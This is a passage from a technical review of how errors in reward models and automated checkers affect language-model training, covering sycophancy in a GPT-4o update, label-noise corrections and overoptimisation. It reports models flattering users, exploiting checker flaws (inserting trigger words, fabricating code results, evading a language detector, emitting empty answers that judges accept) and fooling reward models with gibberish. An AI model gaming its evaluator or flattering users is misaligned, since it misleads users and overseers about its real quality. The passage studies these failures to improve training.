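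For pairs they had not trained on, the models relied on simple rules, favouring longer, more complex replies and those that complied with the request. If a user had preferred a short reply or a refusal, the models usually had to train on that pair to get it right. In PRISM, the preferred reply in the most memorised pairs was often very brief, sometimes a single word.

Flattery and agreement with the user, taken together, had little effect on these reward models, so a bias that matters in one set of ratings may be weak in another.

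The conclusions were the same for a larger model from the same family. The main limitation is that each pair was absent from only five training sets, so its memorisation score is imprecise. The analysis also finds associations between features and predictions but does not establish what causes the models' choices.

### Why accuracy on held-back pairs can mislead

Developers usually test a reward model on pairs that they held back from training. If the same raters labeled both sets, the test labels have the same bias as the training labels. Suppose the longer reply is better in 550 of 1,000 test pairs, and raters choose it in all of those and in another 250 where it is worse. An evaluator that always picks the longer reply will agree with 800 of the labels, while a perfect judge of quality will agree with only 750.

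The word counter is right about quality in 55% of cases and the perfect judge in all of them, but the test ranks the word counter higher. A developer who used this test to choose between reward models would pick the worse one.

Quirks in how data is collected can inflate a reward model's test accuracy even when every label is correct. If PRISM's 21 models appear in both the training and test pairs, a reward model that recognises their styles will do better on both. This advantage disappears when the reward model starts training a generator, because all the outputs it compares then come from the same model.

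Verhoeven and colleagues recommend holding back entire groups of users, or all the replies from certain models, from training. They point to RewardBench 2, a newer test of reward models, whose developers removed prompts resembling those in common training data. Reward models' accuracy fell markedly on this test.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's sycophantic GPT-4o update probably benefited from a similar overlap between training and testing. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of scores for qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the replies. The April 2025 update added a score based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI had found these ratings useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, but it later concluded that they can favour agreeable replies.

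Before release, OpenAI tried the update on a small number of users and looked at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, their choices between replies and how much they used the model. The update had also been trained on such ratings, so a model that had learned to earn them through flattery would probably do well in this trial.

The company's other tests covered maths, coding, chat and personality, but no test in its launch process measured sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk, and research on related problems was under way. The expert testers who felt something was off were mostly worried about tone and style.

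By Sunday 27 April, two days after completing the release, OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving. That night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's first account of the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed it to too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. The fuller account of 2 May added that OpenAI would add sycophancy tests to its launch process. OpenAI also said it would block releases over personality or honesty problems, even when user trials went well.

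The episode is good evidence that a large company's testing can miss biased ratings. It does not show how much the ratings contributed, because the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, and OpenAI presented its explanation of their combined effect as an early assessment.

### Better instructions and finer grades

The most direct remedy is to collect better judgements. Stiennon and colleagues supervised their raters closely after an earlier project had disappointing results. People liked the new summaries much better, but the team had also used larger models and changed how it collected comparisons, so it is unclear how much the closer supervision contributed. Better instructions also help only if raters can see the difference in quality and the instructions set the right standard.

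Asking raters how much better one reply is than another gives the reward model more information than asking only which is better. Afsharrad and colleagues found that a model trained on graded preferences made 282 errors on RewardBench, compared with 433 for one trained only on the direction of each preference. When it did make errors, the gap between the two replies' scores averaged 0.50, compared with 3.83 for the other model. Some of that difference may be due to smaller scores overall, because their method penalises large values.

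The gain depends on the baseline. Compared with three existing ways of using grades, the paper's main method had the highest average score on RewardBench in three of six combinations of model and dataset. The method assumes that the grades form a consistent scale, which it learns from the data, and if all the raters preferred longer responses, it would reproduce that preference.

### Correcting the loss

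If developers know how often labels are wrong, they can correct for it without knowing which ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a version of DPO that does this. For an error rate ε, it replaces the usual loss with

[ (1 − ε) · loss(label as given) − ε · loss(label reversed) ] / (1 − 2ε).

If reply A scores 1.5 higher than reply B, the ordinary loss is 0.20 when the label favours A and 1.70 when it favours B. With ε = 0.2, the corrected losses are −0.30 and 2.20. If A is really the better reply, the label will favour A 80% of the time, and the average corrected loss will be 0.8 × (−0.30) + 0.2 × 2.20 = 0.20, the same as the ordinary loss with a correct label.

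The method increases variation because the two possible losses are now further apart. As ε approaches one half, the divisor approaches zero and the method stops working. It also assumes every label has the same known chance of being wrong, which is unrealistic if errors cluster on hard prompts.

### Filtering and a few clean labels

SelectiveRM, which Pan and colleagues proposed alongside their noise estimates, leaves labels that seem wrong out of the reward model's update. It represents each reply as a list of numbers that reflects its meaning, then checks how well the reply's label fits the model's predictions for similar replies. The developer sets the share of labels to keep, ideally one minus the error rate.

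When the researchers reversed 20% of labels, this filter cut the reward model's mean squared error by 24% on HelpSteer, to 0.063, and by 36% on PKU-SafeRLHF, to 0.057. It relies on wrong labels differing from the labels on similar replies. If most raters consistently prefer long answers, the filter may discard the labels from the few who correctly chose a short one.

CleanRM, from October 2026, uses a small set of trusted labels to estimate how unreliable the others are. For each reply, a small network predicts the chance that it was labeled bad if it is good, and the chance that it was labeled good if it is bad. Training adjusts these two error rates until the replies and their corrected labels, taken together, resemble the trusted set. The reward model then trains with a corrected loss like the one above, but with separate error rates for each reply.

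Pan and colleagues treated 5% of the training labels as clean and corrupted the rest, with error rates that varied from reply to reply. The table gives R², the share of the variation in the uncorrupted test labels that each reward model explained. A negative value means the model's predictions were worse than always guessing the average label.

| Training method | Assumption about errors | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
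|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None that matter | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with a single error rate | Equally likely for every reply | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| SelectiveRM | Wrong labels disagree with those of similar replies | 0.286 | 0.458 | 0.769 |
| Full CleanRM | Rates vary, and a clean sample reveals how | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

SelectiveRM achieved most of CleanRM's advantage over ordinary training without using any clean labels. CleanRM had the highest R² and lowest squared error of the 22 methods in the full comparison, but several others had a lower average absolute error.

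Better reward models led to better generators. Qwen3-8B trained with GRPO had a safety score of 0.665 with the ordinary reward model and 0.794 with CleanRM on HarmBench, which tests resistance to harmful requests.

The simulated errors matched CleanRM's assumption that error rates vary, so the test suited the method. The test also covered only ratings of single replies, and the researchers leave comparisons between two replies to future work. The "clean" labels were the datasets' original ratings converted to good or bad, so they kept any bias the original raters had. In practice, developers could get trusted labels from experts or by having several people rate the same reply. Using several raters averages out accidental mistakes, but if they all like long answers, CleanRM will treat that preference as correct.

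## Which evaluator errors slow training and which ruin it

Suppose two checkers each accept 10% of a generator's wrong answers. One makes these mistakes at random, and the other accepts any wrong answer containing the word "certainly". Both would have the same error rate when tested on a fixed set of outputs. During training, the generator can't make the random mistakes more likely, but it can learn to write "certainly" in every answer, which would raise the second checker's error rate from 10% to 100%.

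In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) call an error *random* if its probability depends only on whether the output is right. An error is *systematic* if its probability also depends on something else about the question or the output, such as a keyword or format. The mistakes Xin found in maths checkers were systematic, since the same punctuation caused the same rejection every time.

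### Random errors

A single number summarises the effect of random errors on an evaluator that scores outputs 0 or 1:

J = 1 − false-positive rate − false-negative rate.

The false-positive rate is the share of wrong outputs that the evaluator accepts, and the false-negative rate is the share of right outputs that it rejects. Suppose these are 0.2 and 0.1. A right output then scores 0.9 on average and a wrong one 0.2. The gap between them, J, is 0.7, compared with 1 for a perfect checker. Subtracting a baseline removes the 0.2 that both averages share, so the average push towards right outputs is 0.7 times as strong as with a perfect checker. If 40% of all scores are flipped at random, both error rates are 0.4 and J is only 0.2.

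Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out how J affects a whole run of GRPO. As long as J is above zero, wrong outputs keep losing probability and noise only slows training. A J of 0.5 roughly doubles the number of steps needed. At zero, the scores don't push training toward right or wrong outputs, and below zero, wrong outputs gain probability until they dominate.

Noise does more harm on hard questions because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the scores. If half of the outputs are right, flipping 40% of the scores leaves a fifth of the signal, the fraction given by J. If only 5% are right, the same flips also raise the standard deviation from 0.22 to 0.49, which leaves about an eleventh of the signal.

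To test the theory, Rad and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs and randomly changed some of the test verdicts. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of held-back problems. The table gives the average of five runs after 1,410 training steps.

| False-positive rate | False-negative rate | J | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.7 | 18.6% |
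| 0 | 0.70 | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 0.70 | 0 | 0.3 | 14.6% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 13.4% |
| 0.60 | 0.50 | −0.1 | 0.2% |

Learning changes direction where the theory predicts. Output length may partly explain the fall to 0.2%, because the software gave overlong outputs a score of zero, which rejected some correct answers and lowered J further.

False positives did more harm than false negatives at the same J, probably because most outputs were wrong at the start. If 130 of 1,000 outputs are right, an evaluator that makes only false negatives, at a rate of 0.7, rewards 39 outputs, all of them right. One that makes only false positives, at the same rate, rewards all 130 right outputs and 609 wrong ones.

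The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would have caught up. The theory predicts that they would, but only without a KL penalty. With a penalty, the generator settles where the push from the scores balances the pull back towards the original model. A lower J weakens only the push, so the generator settles at a lower accuracy and extra training steps don't help. Gupta and Joshi use this to explain a study with a KL penalty, a fixed training budget and no clipping, in which random flips lowered performance by 0.2 to 30.7 points, depending on the model.

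### Flipping 40% of the scores

The best-known evidence that models tolerate noise comes from *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit* by Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025). They used PPO to train Qwen2.5-7B on maths problems and reversed the scores of every output for a random 40% of questions. The model's accuracy on MATH-500 still rose from about 5% to a peak of 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without noise. Training failed when they reversed the scores for 50% of questions, where J is zero.

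In another experiment in the same paper, Lv and colleagues rewarded the model for using any of 40 phrases typical of step-by-step reasoning, such as "we know that", and never checked its answers. Accuracy peaked at 70.2%, so most of the rise from 5% needed no information about which answers were right. The 72.0% is therefore weak evidence of how well the model learned from noisy verdicts. Accuracy later fell in the phrase experiment because the model kept revisiting its reasoning until it ran out of space to answer.

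Llama-3.1-8B was much less tolerant. With 30% of questions flipped, J is 0.4 and the theory predicts slow learning, but the model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell to zero.

The effect of flipped scores also depends on whether they flip by whole group or one at a time. Reversing every score in a group reverses every advantage. With a 40% chance of reversal, the average advantage is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 times the correct one, and right and wrong outputs in the same group still get different scores. Flipping scores one at a time can give a right and a wrong output the same score, or two right outputs different scores. Suppose all eight outputs to a prompt are right. Reversing the whole group gives eight zeros and no update, but reversing one score gives that correct output an advantage of −2.65. If each score has a 10% chance of flipping, at least one of the eight flips 57% of the time.

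*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) compared flipping the scores of whole groups of outputs with flipping the scores of single outputs. It trained models on short Python exercises and measured the average share of tests that their programs passed. Qwen3-8B's best result was 0.900 with correct scores, 0.891 with 10% of groups flipped and 0.864 with 10% of single outputs flipped. The last figure rests on only two runs, but it contradicts Lv and colleagues, who had argued that flipping single outputs barely counts as noise. With whole-group flips, the loss late in training stayed within 1 point at rates up to 20% and reached 2 points at 30%. The test had only 90 problems, and the true effect at 20% could plausibly range from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8.

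### Planting errors in a perfect checker

Plesner and colleagues picked new errors at random each time a prompt came up, so the model had no pattern to learn. Egashira and colleagues studied errors that follow a pattern. They used sums that a program can check perfectly, such as 332.419 − 993.538 + 740.756, and planted one kind of error at a time in the checker. They trained Qwen3-1.7B and OLMo3-7B for 500 steps, with new questions at every step, and tracked true accuracy with the unaltered checker.

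They distinguish four outcomes. Training is *ideal* when the checker makes practically no errors. In a *delay*, accuracy lags behind ideal training but reaches a similar level. In a *plateau*, it rises but stops well short of that level. In a *collapse*, it eventually falls, usually to almost nothing. The table gives accuracy on 500 new questions.

| Planted error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B | Outcome |
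|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 20.6% | 16.2% | |
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% | Ideal |
| Accepts a random half of wrong answers | 82.2% | 87.4% | Delay |
| Rejects a random half of right answers | 84.1% | 80.0% | Delay |
| Rejects right answers in a common maths format | 85.2% | 93.0% | Delay |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% | Plateau |
| Accepts any output containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% | Plateau |
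| Accepts any output containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% | Collapse |

OLMo was still 13.5 points short at the end of training, at 80.0%, so "delay" understates its shortfall. With that exception, random errors and systematic false negatives did little lasting damage, while systematic false positives did a great deal.

A model can learn to work around a systematic false negative. In an extreme case, the checker rejected every answer written in English, so at first it rejected nearly everything. Qwen switched to Chinese, and OLMo added repetitive English words that made the language detector misclassify its answers. Both then learned the arithmetic, but later than usual. If the checker rejects every answer to a class of questions, however, the model can't work around the error because it gets no signal about those questions.

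### Why "Certainly" and "python" had different effects

Replies containing either word earned full marks regardless of the answer, but the models wrote different things alongside each word. After opening with "Certainly", they usually reasoned normally. When they mentioned Python, they wrote code they couldn't run and then made up the result. For the sum above, one such reply gave about −33 instead of 79.637.

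Egashira and colleagues measure this with the *conditional advantage* of a pattern. They calculate every output's advantage using the correct checker, then average it over the outputs that contain the pattern:

C(pattern) = average correct advantage of the outputs containing the pattern.

Suppose four of eight outputs are right, so the right ones have an advantage of +1 and the wrong ones −1. If three outputs contain a phrase and two of those are right, the phrase's conditional advantage is (1 + 1 − 1)/3 = 0.33. If only one of the three is right, the conditional advantage is −0.33.

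When the conditional advantage is positive, rewarding the pattern also rewards good work for a while. Eventually almost every output contains the pattern and scores 1, so all advantages become zero, learning stops and accuracy plateaus. When the conditional advantage is negative, the checker rewards behaviour that produces wrong answers, and accuracy collapses. The sign depends on the model and the task. In the random-reward experiments, Qwen2.5-Math-7B was more often correct when it wrote code that it couldn't run, so that habit would have had a positive conditional advantage there.

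How often the model uses the pattern at the start also matters. The researchers chose 51 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its outputs, and trained it once for each phrase, with that phrase as the planted error. Four of them show the range.

| Phrase the checker rewarded | Initial frequency | Conditional advantage | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
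| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

"Reason step by" comes from the instructions in the prompt, and the model learned to repeat them instead of answering. "Let me verify" had almost the same conditional advantage but was half as common. It disappeared before the checker had rewarded it often enough to make it spread, and the run ended close to ideal. Each phrase had only one run, and a time limit cut some runs short, so these results don't give a precise frequency at which a phrase becomes dangerous.

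An error that can ruin training does no harm if the model never triggers it. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which had already learned to follow instructions, never wrote "python" during training, so that planted error had no effect on it. An error that occurs only some of the time is also harder to exploit. When the checker rewarded "python" 80% of the time, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy began to collapse but started recovering after about 100 steps. At 50%, training was nearly normal.

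### A lower error rate with a worse result

The checker that accepted approximate answers caused a plateau. Within about 50 steps the models could get close enough to score 1 almost every time, and more exact answers earned no extra reward. Egashira and colleagues then halved the range of accepted wrong answers by allowing errors only above the right answer or only below it. The new checker made strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but training went worse, especially for OLMo.

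If the right answer is 80 and the checker accepts anything from 72 to 88, a model with imprecise arithmetic has the best chance of being accepted if it aims for 80. If the checker accepts only 80 to 88, the best target is 84, which is wrong. The one-sided tolerance therefore trains the model to overestimate.

In another experiment, the researchers alternated between the faulty checker and the correct one. Using the correct checker in one step out of ten was enough to turn a plateau into a delay, but preventing the collapse caused by "python" required using it in every second step. Even in successful runs, the models mostly kept producing the rewarded pattern, combined with correct reasoning. The faulty checker then gave every output the same score, so only the correct checker guided training.

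Three repeat runs and a test on a 32-billion-weight version of OLMo gave the same broad results. But all of them used the same arithmetic task, and real evaluators can have several kinds of error at once.

### Is noisy data tolerable or destructive?

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, dispute the idea that models tolerate noise. They re-examined the supposedly wrong answers that Shao and colleagues had used as references when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Of 20 they checked, 8 were right. After a fuller check with GPT-5 Pro, a matching program and a language-model judge, they removed 16.4% of the set.

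The same model, trained on the remaining 12,769 wrong answers, scored 9.0 points lower on MATH-500 than a model trained on correct answers, and 8.5 to 10.0 points lower on competition problems. It did no better than a model rewarded only for putting its answer in a box. With several attempts per problem, it solved fewer problems than the original model.

The experiments on the two sides used different kinds of noise. Under random flips, a right answer still scores higher on average than a wrong one as long as flips affect fewer than half of the cases. A wrong reference answer gives every right output a 0 and one particular wrong answer a 1 each time the question comes up. If 30% of wrong outputs give that answer, J for the question is 1 − 0.3 − 1 = −0.3.

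Averaging J over all questions hides this. Suppose 40% of the questions have wrong references like that one and the rest have correct ones. The average J is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−0.3) = 0.48, which looks much better than the 0.2 from 40% random flips. But training consistently pushes the model towards a wrong answer on 40% of the questions.

These wrong answers were also easy for the model to learn, because it had produced them itself. Its average training score was 149% higher than with correct references. Zhu and Kang call this a "confirmation bias loop", in which training rewards the model for mistakes it already tends to make.

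Human mistakes have a similar effect. Zhu and Kang checked 600 examples from a dataset that pairs questions with database queries and found that 372 of the queries were wrong. Models with 32 to 685 billion weights scored 5.7 to 12.1 points lower after training on the original examples than on corrected ones.

Gupta and Joshi likewise attribute most of the conflict to the type of noise. Some of it also comes from wording. The "tolerable" 40% flips lowered the performance of Lv and colleagues' model by 3.8 points, while "destructive" wrong references lowered performance by 1.5 points when they made up 10% of the data and 9.8 points when they made up all of it. Both sides found that noisy training could still improve a Qwen model's first attempts.

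### How much depends on the model

Rahman and colleagues also had each model answer a question 96 times and used its most common wrong answer as the reference. Qwen models still improved on new problems when almost all the references were wrong. Llama models earned high training scores but did worse on new problems, which suggests that they had memorised the wrong answers.

Memorised tests could explain part of Qwen's apparent tolerance, as Wu and colleagues argued in the case of random rewards. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) argues that how well a model can already do the task matters more. In its experiments, random rewards did not help Llama-3.1-8B with maths, but they improved both Llama and Qwen2.5-7B on certain logic tasks that suited them. Neither model benefited on harder logic puzzles.

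Generalising from the research so far is therefore risky, because nearly all the training studies in Gupta and Joshi's survey used Qwen models, which may be unusually good at exploiting evaluator errors as well as tolerating them. In one experiment the survey describes, six models learned from examples that included a little reward hacking. Two of them, both Qwen models, then hacked the evaluator during reinforcement learning, and their true quality collapsed. The other four, including Llama-3.1-8B, hacked little or not at all.

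### Errors in real tests and judges

Naturally occurring evaluator errors may be too scattered for a model to exploit. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) examined short Python exercises whose tests sometimes accept incorrect programs. According to Gupta and Joshi, these mistakes inflated the training score by 8.4 points but changed accuracy on held-back problems by only 0.2 points, and they did not become more common over 800 steps. Each faulty test accepted wrong programs for its own exercise, so the model had no general trick to learn.

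Even so, errors that a generator can't exploit may harm its performance on other tasks. According to the survey, noisy maths training in Cai and colleagues' experiments cut Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 73.9% to 43.9%.

Language-model judges are riskier. Plesner and colleagues replaced their Python tests with a judge that read each program and predicted whether it would pass. Qwen3-8B reached a best score of 0.871 when trained with a 30-billion-weight judge, close to the 0.900 it reached with real tests. With a 4-billion-weight judge, its score peaked early at 0.704, then fell to 0.652, while the scores the judge gave kept rising. Both judges accepted more than 90% of the correct programs, so checking that rate alone would not have revealed the problem. The researchers did only one training run with each judge.

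In another study in the survey, judges that were at least 92% accurate improved a generator, while those that were 81% accurate or less made it worse than before training. If an 81% accurate judge made random errors equally often on right and wrong answers, its J would be 0.62, and the generator should have improved slowly. The generator's decline suggests that the errors were neither random nor evenly spread.

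The survey also describes generators learning to exploit judges that accept non-answers. Their outputs shrank to a stock opening phrase or to nothing, yet still earned full marks. In one experiment this happened in half of the runs, even though the runs differed only in their random starting conditions.

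## Optimising beyond what the evaluator knows

Egashira and colleagues had to add errors to a perfect checker. A reward model already makes errors, and it is most likely to make them on outputs unlike those it was trained on. Even a large set of comparisons covers only a tiny part of what a generator could write. The training loss depends only on the scores of the outputs in those comparisons, so two reward models can fit the data equally well but give different scores to all other outputs.

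Suppose a reply of x hundred words is worth 2x − x²/4, and people have compared only replies of 100 to 200 words. Over that range, quality rises from 1.75 to 3, so a reward model that scores longer replies higher ranks every pair correctly, including the pairs held back for testing. Beyond 400 words, extra length makes replies worse. If the reward model's score keeps rising in a straight line, an 800-word reply scores 10.5, although it is worth 0. Gao and colleagues report that optimised generators wrote very long answers where a short one would have been better.

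Researchers call a mismatch between the outputs an evaluator learned from and those it scores *distribution shift*. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), this shift can make scores less accurate or easier to exploit.

Optimisation also favours the evaluator's mistakes, because the output with the highest score may be good, overrated or both. Khalaf and colleagues compare this to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder has usually overestimated the item's value.

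The curse is worst where the evaluator is least certain. Imagine 1,000 outputs whose quality follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The evaluator's errors average zero for every kind of output, but their standard deviation is 0.3 for 990 familiar outputs and 3 for ten unfamiliar ones. One of the unfamiliar outputs gets the highest score about 78% of the time. When that happens, its quality averages 0.55 standard deviations above the mean. Without those ten, the highest-scoring output would average 3.1 standard deviations above the mean.

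Optimisation can even find nonsense that outscores good answers. In *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*, Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) tested a reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2. It gave GPT-5's answers an average score of 17.5 and random strings of tokens −3.4. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to search for high-scoring text outside natural language, and found gibberish that averaged more than 30 points and beat almost all of GPT-5's answers. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce such text because it starts from a fluent generator. But the experiment shows that optimisation can find rare kinds of nonsense that score highly, even when the reward model gives random strings low scores.

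### A large model in place of human judges

Gao and colleagues replaced human judges with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion weights. It labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the one it scored higher as preferred. The team held back a tenth of the pairs for testing and used the rest to train smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights. They then optimised a generator of 1.2 billion weights against each small model, using best-of-n or PPO, and tracked how the gold model scored its outputs.

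The gold score rose and then fell with both methods. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting generator, these formulas fitted the results:

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · ln d).

The starting generator's average gold score is set to zero. The constant a mainly determines how fast quality rises at first, and b determines how strongly overoptimisation lowers it. The table shows the best-of-n curve for a = 1 and b = 0.3, using the standard formula for the KL divergence.

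| n | KL (nats) | d | True quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.80 |
| 43 | 2.78 | 1.67 | 0.83 |
| 256 | 4.55 | 2.13 | 0.77 |
| 8,192 | 8.01 | 2.83 | 0.43 |

The curve is flat near its peak, so stopping early loses little of the possible gain. Sixteen samples are enough to get 96% of the maximum. At about n = 182,000, the selected output would be no better than a random one. In general, the gain peaks at d = a/(2b), where it equals a²/(4b), so halving b would double the maximum gain.

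With the same a and b, the reinforcement learning curve would peak at 106 nats instead of 2.8. The fitted constants differed between the two methods, so this doesn't mean reinforcement learning is safer. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score instead of KL divergence, the methods looked much more alike, although reinforcement learning reached a higher peak.

The team chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results only up to n = 1,000, and the formula then predicted the results up to n = 60,000. Larger reward models had smaller values of b, which made them more robust to optimisation. More data also helped, but reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than guessing. Training four times on the same 2,000 comparisons made no difference to the gold score, whereas training on 8,000 different comparisons improved it substantially.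 A larger generator gained less because it started out better, but its quality peaked at almost the same KL divergence as a smaller one's.

Normally distributed errors that are independent of quality can't explain the decline, because they only make the gain smaller. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of b to distribution shift, though they did not isolate the effect of that shift in an experiment.

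The curves are smooth only because they average over many prompts. One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" A small reward model ranked a sponge highest among 10 answers and a description of a tornado highest among 100. It scored the sponge 0.23 and the tornado 0.90, while the gold model scored them 0.48 and −0.34. Among 30,000 answers, the small model ranked a pothole highest, and the gold model scored it 0.55.

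Most people would prefer the sponge to the pothole, so the gold model makes mistakes too. The experiment measures how far small reward models depart from a large one, but not any further difference between the large one and what people want. Maths problems provide a firmer standard because their answers are known. In *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026), accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, also rose and then fell as best-of-n drew more samples.

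### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple formula for how a and b depend on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias took up that question in September 2026, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They proved that with a KL budget of K nats and M comparisons, the average gain in true quality is at most

σ · √( 2 · min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) ).

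Here σ is the standard deviation of quality among possible responses, and p is the chance that any given response suits the prompt. The proof assumes that the quality of each response is drawn independently from the same bell curve. The KL budget sets one limit and the data set another, and the smaller one applies.

The derivation of the KL limit starts with a generator that chooses without any information about quality, so the quality of its choice is a random draw from the bell curve. If the generator's choices then move K nats from that starting point, a standard inequality limits the rise in average quality to at most K/t + tσ²/2, for any positive t. This limit is tightest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K).

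The data limit arises because M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which on average at most 2pM suit the prompt. The comparisons give no information about any other response, so choosing one brings no expected gain. The generator can do no better than pick the best suitable response in the data. The expected maximum of that many draws from a bell curve is at most σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)) above the mean.

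A developer could come close to these limits by comparing every pair among √(2M) responses to rank them, then choosing the best of a random subset small enough to stay within the KL budget. For large budgets and a fixed p, this comes within a factor of √2 of the upper limit.

Data therefore has sharply diminishing returns. If σ is 1 and p is 0.01, the data limit is 3.26 with 10,000 comparisons and 4.45 with a million, so a hundred times as much data raises the limit by only 37%.

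Aouad and colleagues tested the prediction with a gold model of 70 billion weights and smaller reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the small models on 600 to 300,000 comparisons, then used them to select from up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For each amount of data, they recorded the highest gold score reached at any n. The table shows how much of the variation each of four formulas explained for the smallest reward model, trained on noiseless labels.

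| Peak gain grows in proportion to | Variation explained (R²) |
|---|---|
| √(ln M) | 0.992 |
| ln M | 0.990 |
| √M | 0.803 |
| M | 0.571 |

The results rule out the last two formulas but barely distinguish between the first two. With noisy labels, ln M fitted the smallest reward model slightly better, while the predicted square root had a clearer advantage for larger models with noiseless labels. The researchers increased the amount of data by adding prompts, each with 300 comparisons, from two prompts in the smallest set to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the variety of prompts. They selected among finished responses and did not train a generator.

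The result suggests stopping optimisation at a KL budget that grows with ln(pM). A smaller budget gives up some of the gain the data could support, and a larger one adds risk without raising the possible gain. Ten times as many comparisons raise the budget by about 2.3 nats, which for best-of-n means roughly ten times as many samples. Nobody knows p for a real generator, so a developer can use the rule to extend a limit that already works but not to set the first one.

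The theorem predicts that true quality will level off rather than fall. In the researchers' construction, each response's score is its expected quality given the comparisons, so a response that nobody has compared gets an average score and can't be ranked highest by mistake. True quality falls when a reward model gives high scores to responses that its data contain no information about.

### Why the decline is not inevitable

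A constant scoring error does no harm, but other errors can give the curve very different shapes. Wahi illustrates this with two evaluators that make different mistakes and a generator that has five possible outputs.

| Output | Starting probability | True quality | Score from evaluator A | Score from evaluator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 0 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 30% | 0.50 | 0.45 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.85 |
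| 4 | 3.5% | 0.40 | 0.92 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.5% | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.10 |

Evaluator A greatly overrates two rare outputs, and evaluator B overrates the most common one. Best-of-n selection then gives these average true qualities:

| Evaluator | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 4 | n = 8 | n = 64 | n = 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.31 | 0.18 | 0.05 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

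Before optimisation, A picks the better of two different outputs from the starting generator 94% of the time, while B does so only 21% of the time. An ordinary accuracy test would reveal B's mistakes but miss A's, which matter only after selection has made rare outputs common.

A small move from the start can also be more dangerous than a large one. In another of Wahi's examples, a generator that moves 0.013 nats from the start, towards an overrated output, ends up with a score 0.40 too high, while one that moves 0.28 nats in the direction away from that output ends up with a score 0.15 too high.

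Khalaf and colleagues argue that true quality under best-of-n has at most one turning point as n grows. This holds if average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises, but more complicated scoring errors can produce more turns, so a developer who sees quality fall can't be sure that it will keep falling. Suppose outputs are bad in the lower half by score, good from the 50th to the 90th percentile, bad from there to the 99.9th, and good in the top 0.1%. The chance of selecting a good output is 40% with one sample, 61% with three, 10% with 100 and almost 100% with 10,000.

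Sometimes the evaluator stays accurate for a whole training run. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on maths problems with a judge about 15 times its size. Without seeing the reference answers, the judge gave the probability that each answer was correct. After 100 steps, the smaller model's accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% for training on reference answers. The gap between the judge's scores and the answers' actual correctness stayed stable as the smaller model changed.

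The judge was less reliable on problems that the generator mostly failed. On these, it gave answers an average 28% chance of being correct, but only 17% were. The researchers work for the company that built the judge. The training run was also short, at 100 steps, so longer training might still have exposed errors.

### Rare but enormous errors

A KL penalty is meant to keep the generator close to outputs like those the reward model was trained on. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that this protection can fail completely if the reward model's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the probability of an error larger than x eventually shrinks more slowly than e^(−tx) for every positive t. Huge errors are then rare, but not extremely rare.

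A generator can raise its average score by about 1 point if, with probability 1/s, it gives an output that the evaluator overrates by s points, and otherwise behaves as before. The resulting KL divergence from its original behaviour depends on how rare such outputs were to begin with. If one output in s² had an error that large, the divergence is about 0.14 nats for s = 10 and 0.04 nats for s = 100, and it approaches zero as s grows. If the evaluator's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the divergence is about 5 nats for s = 10 and 50 nats for s = 100.

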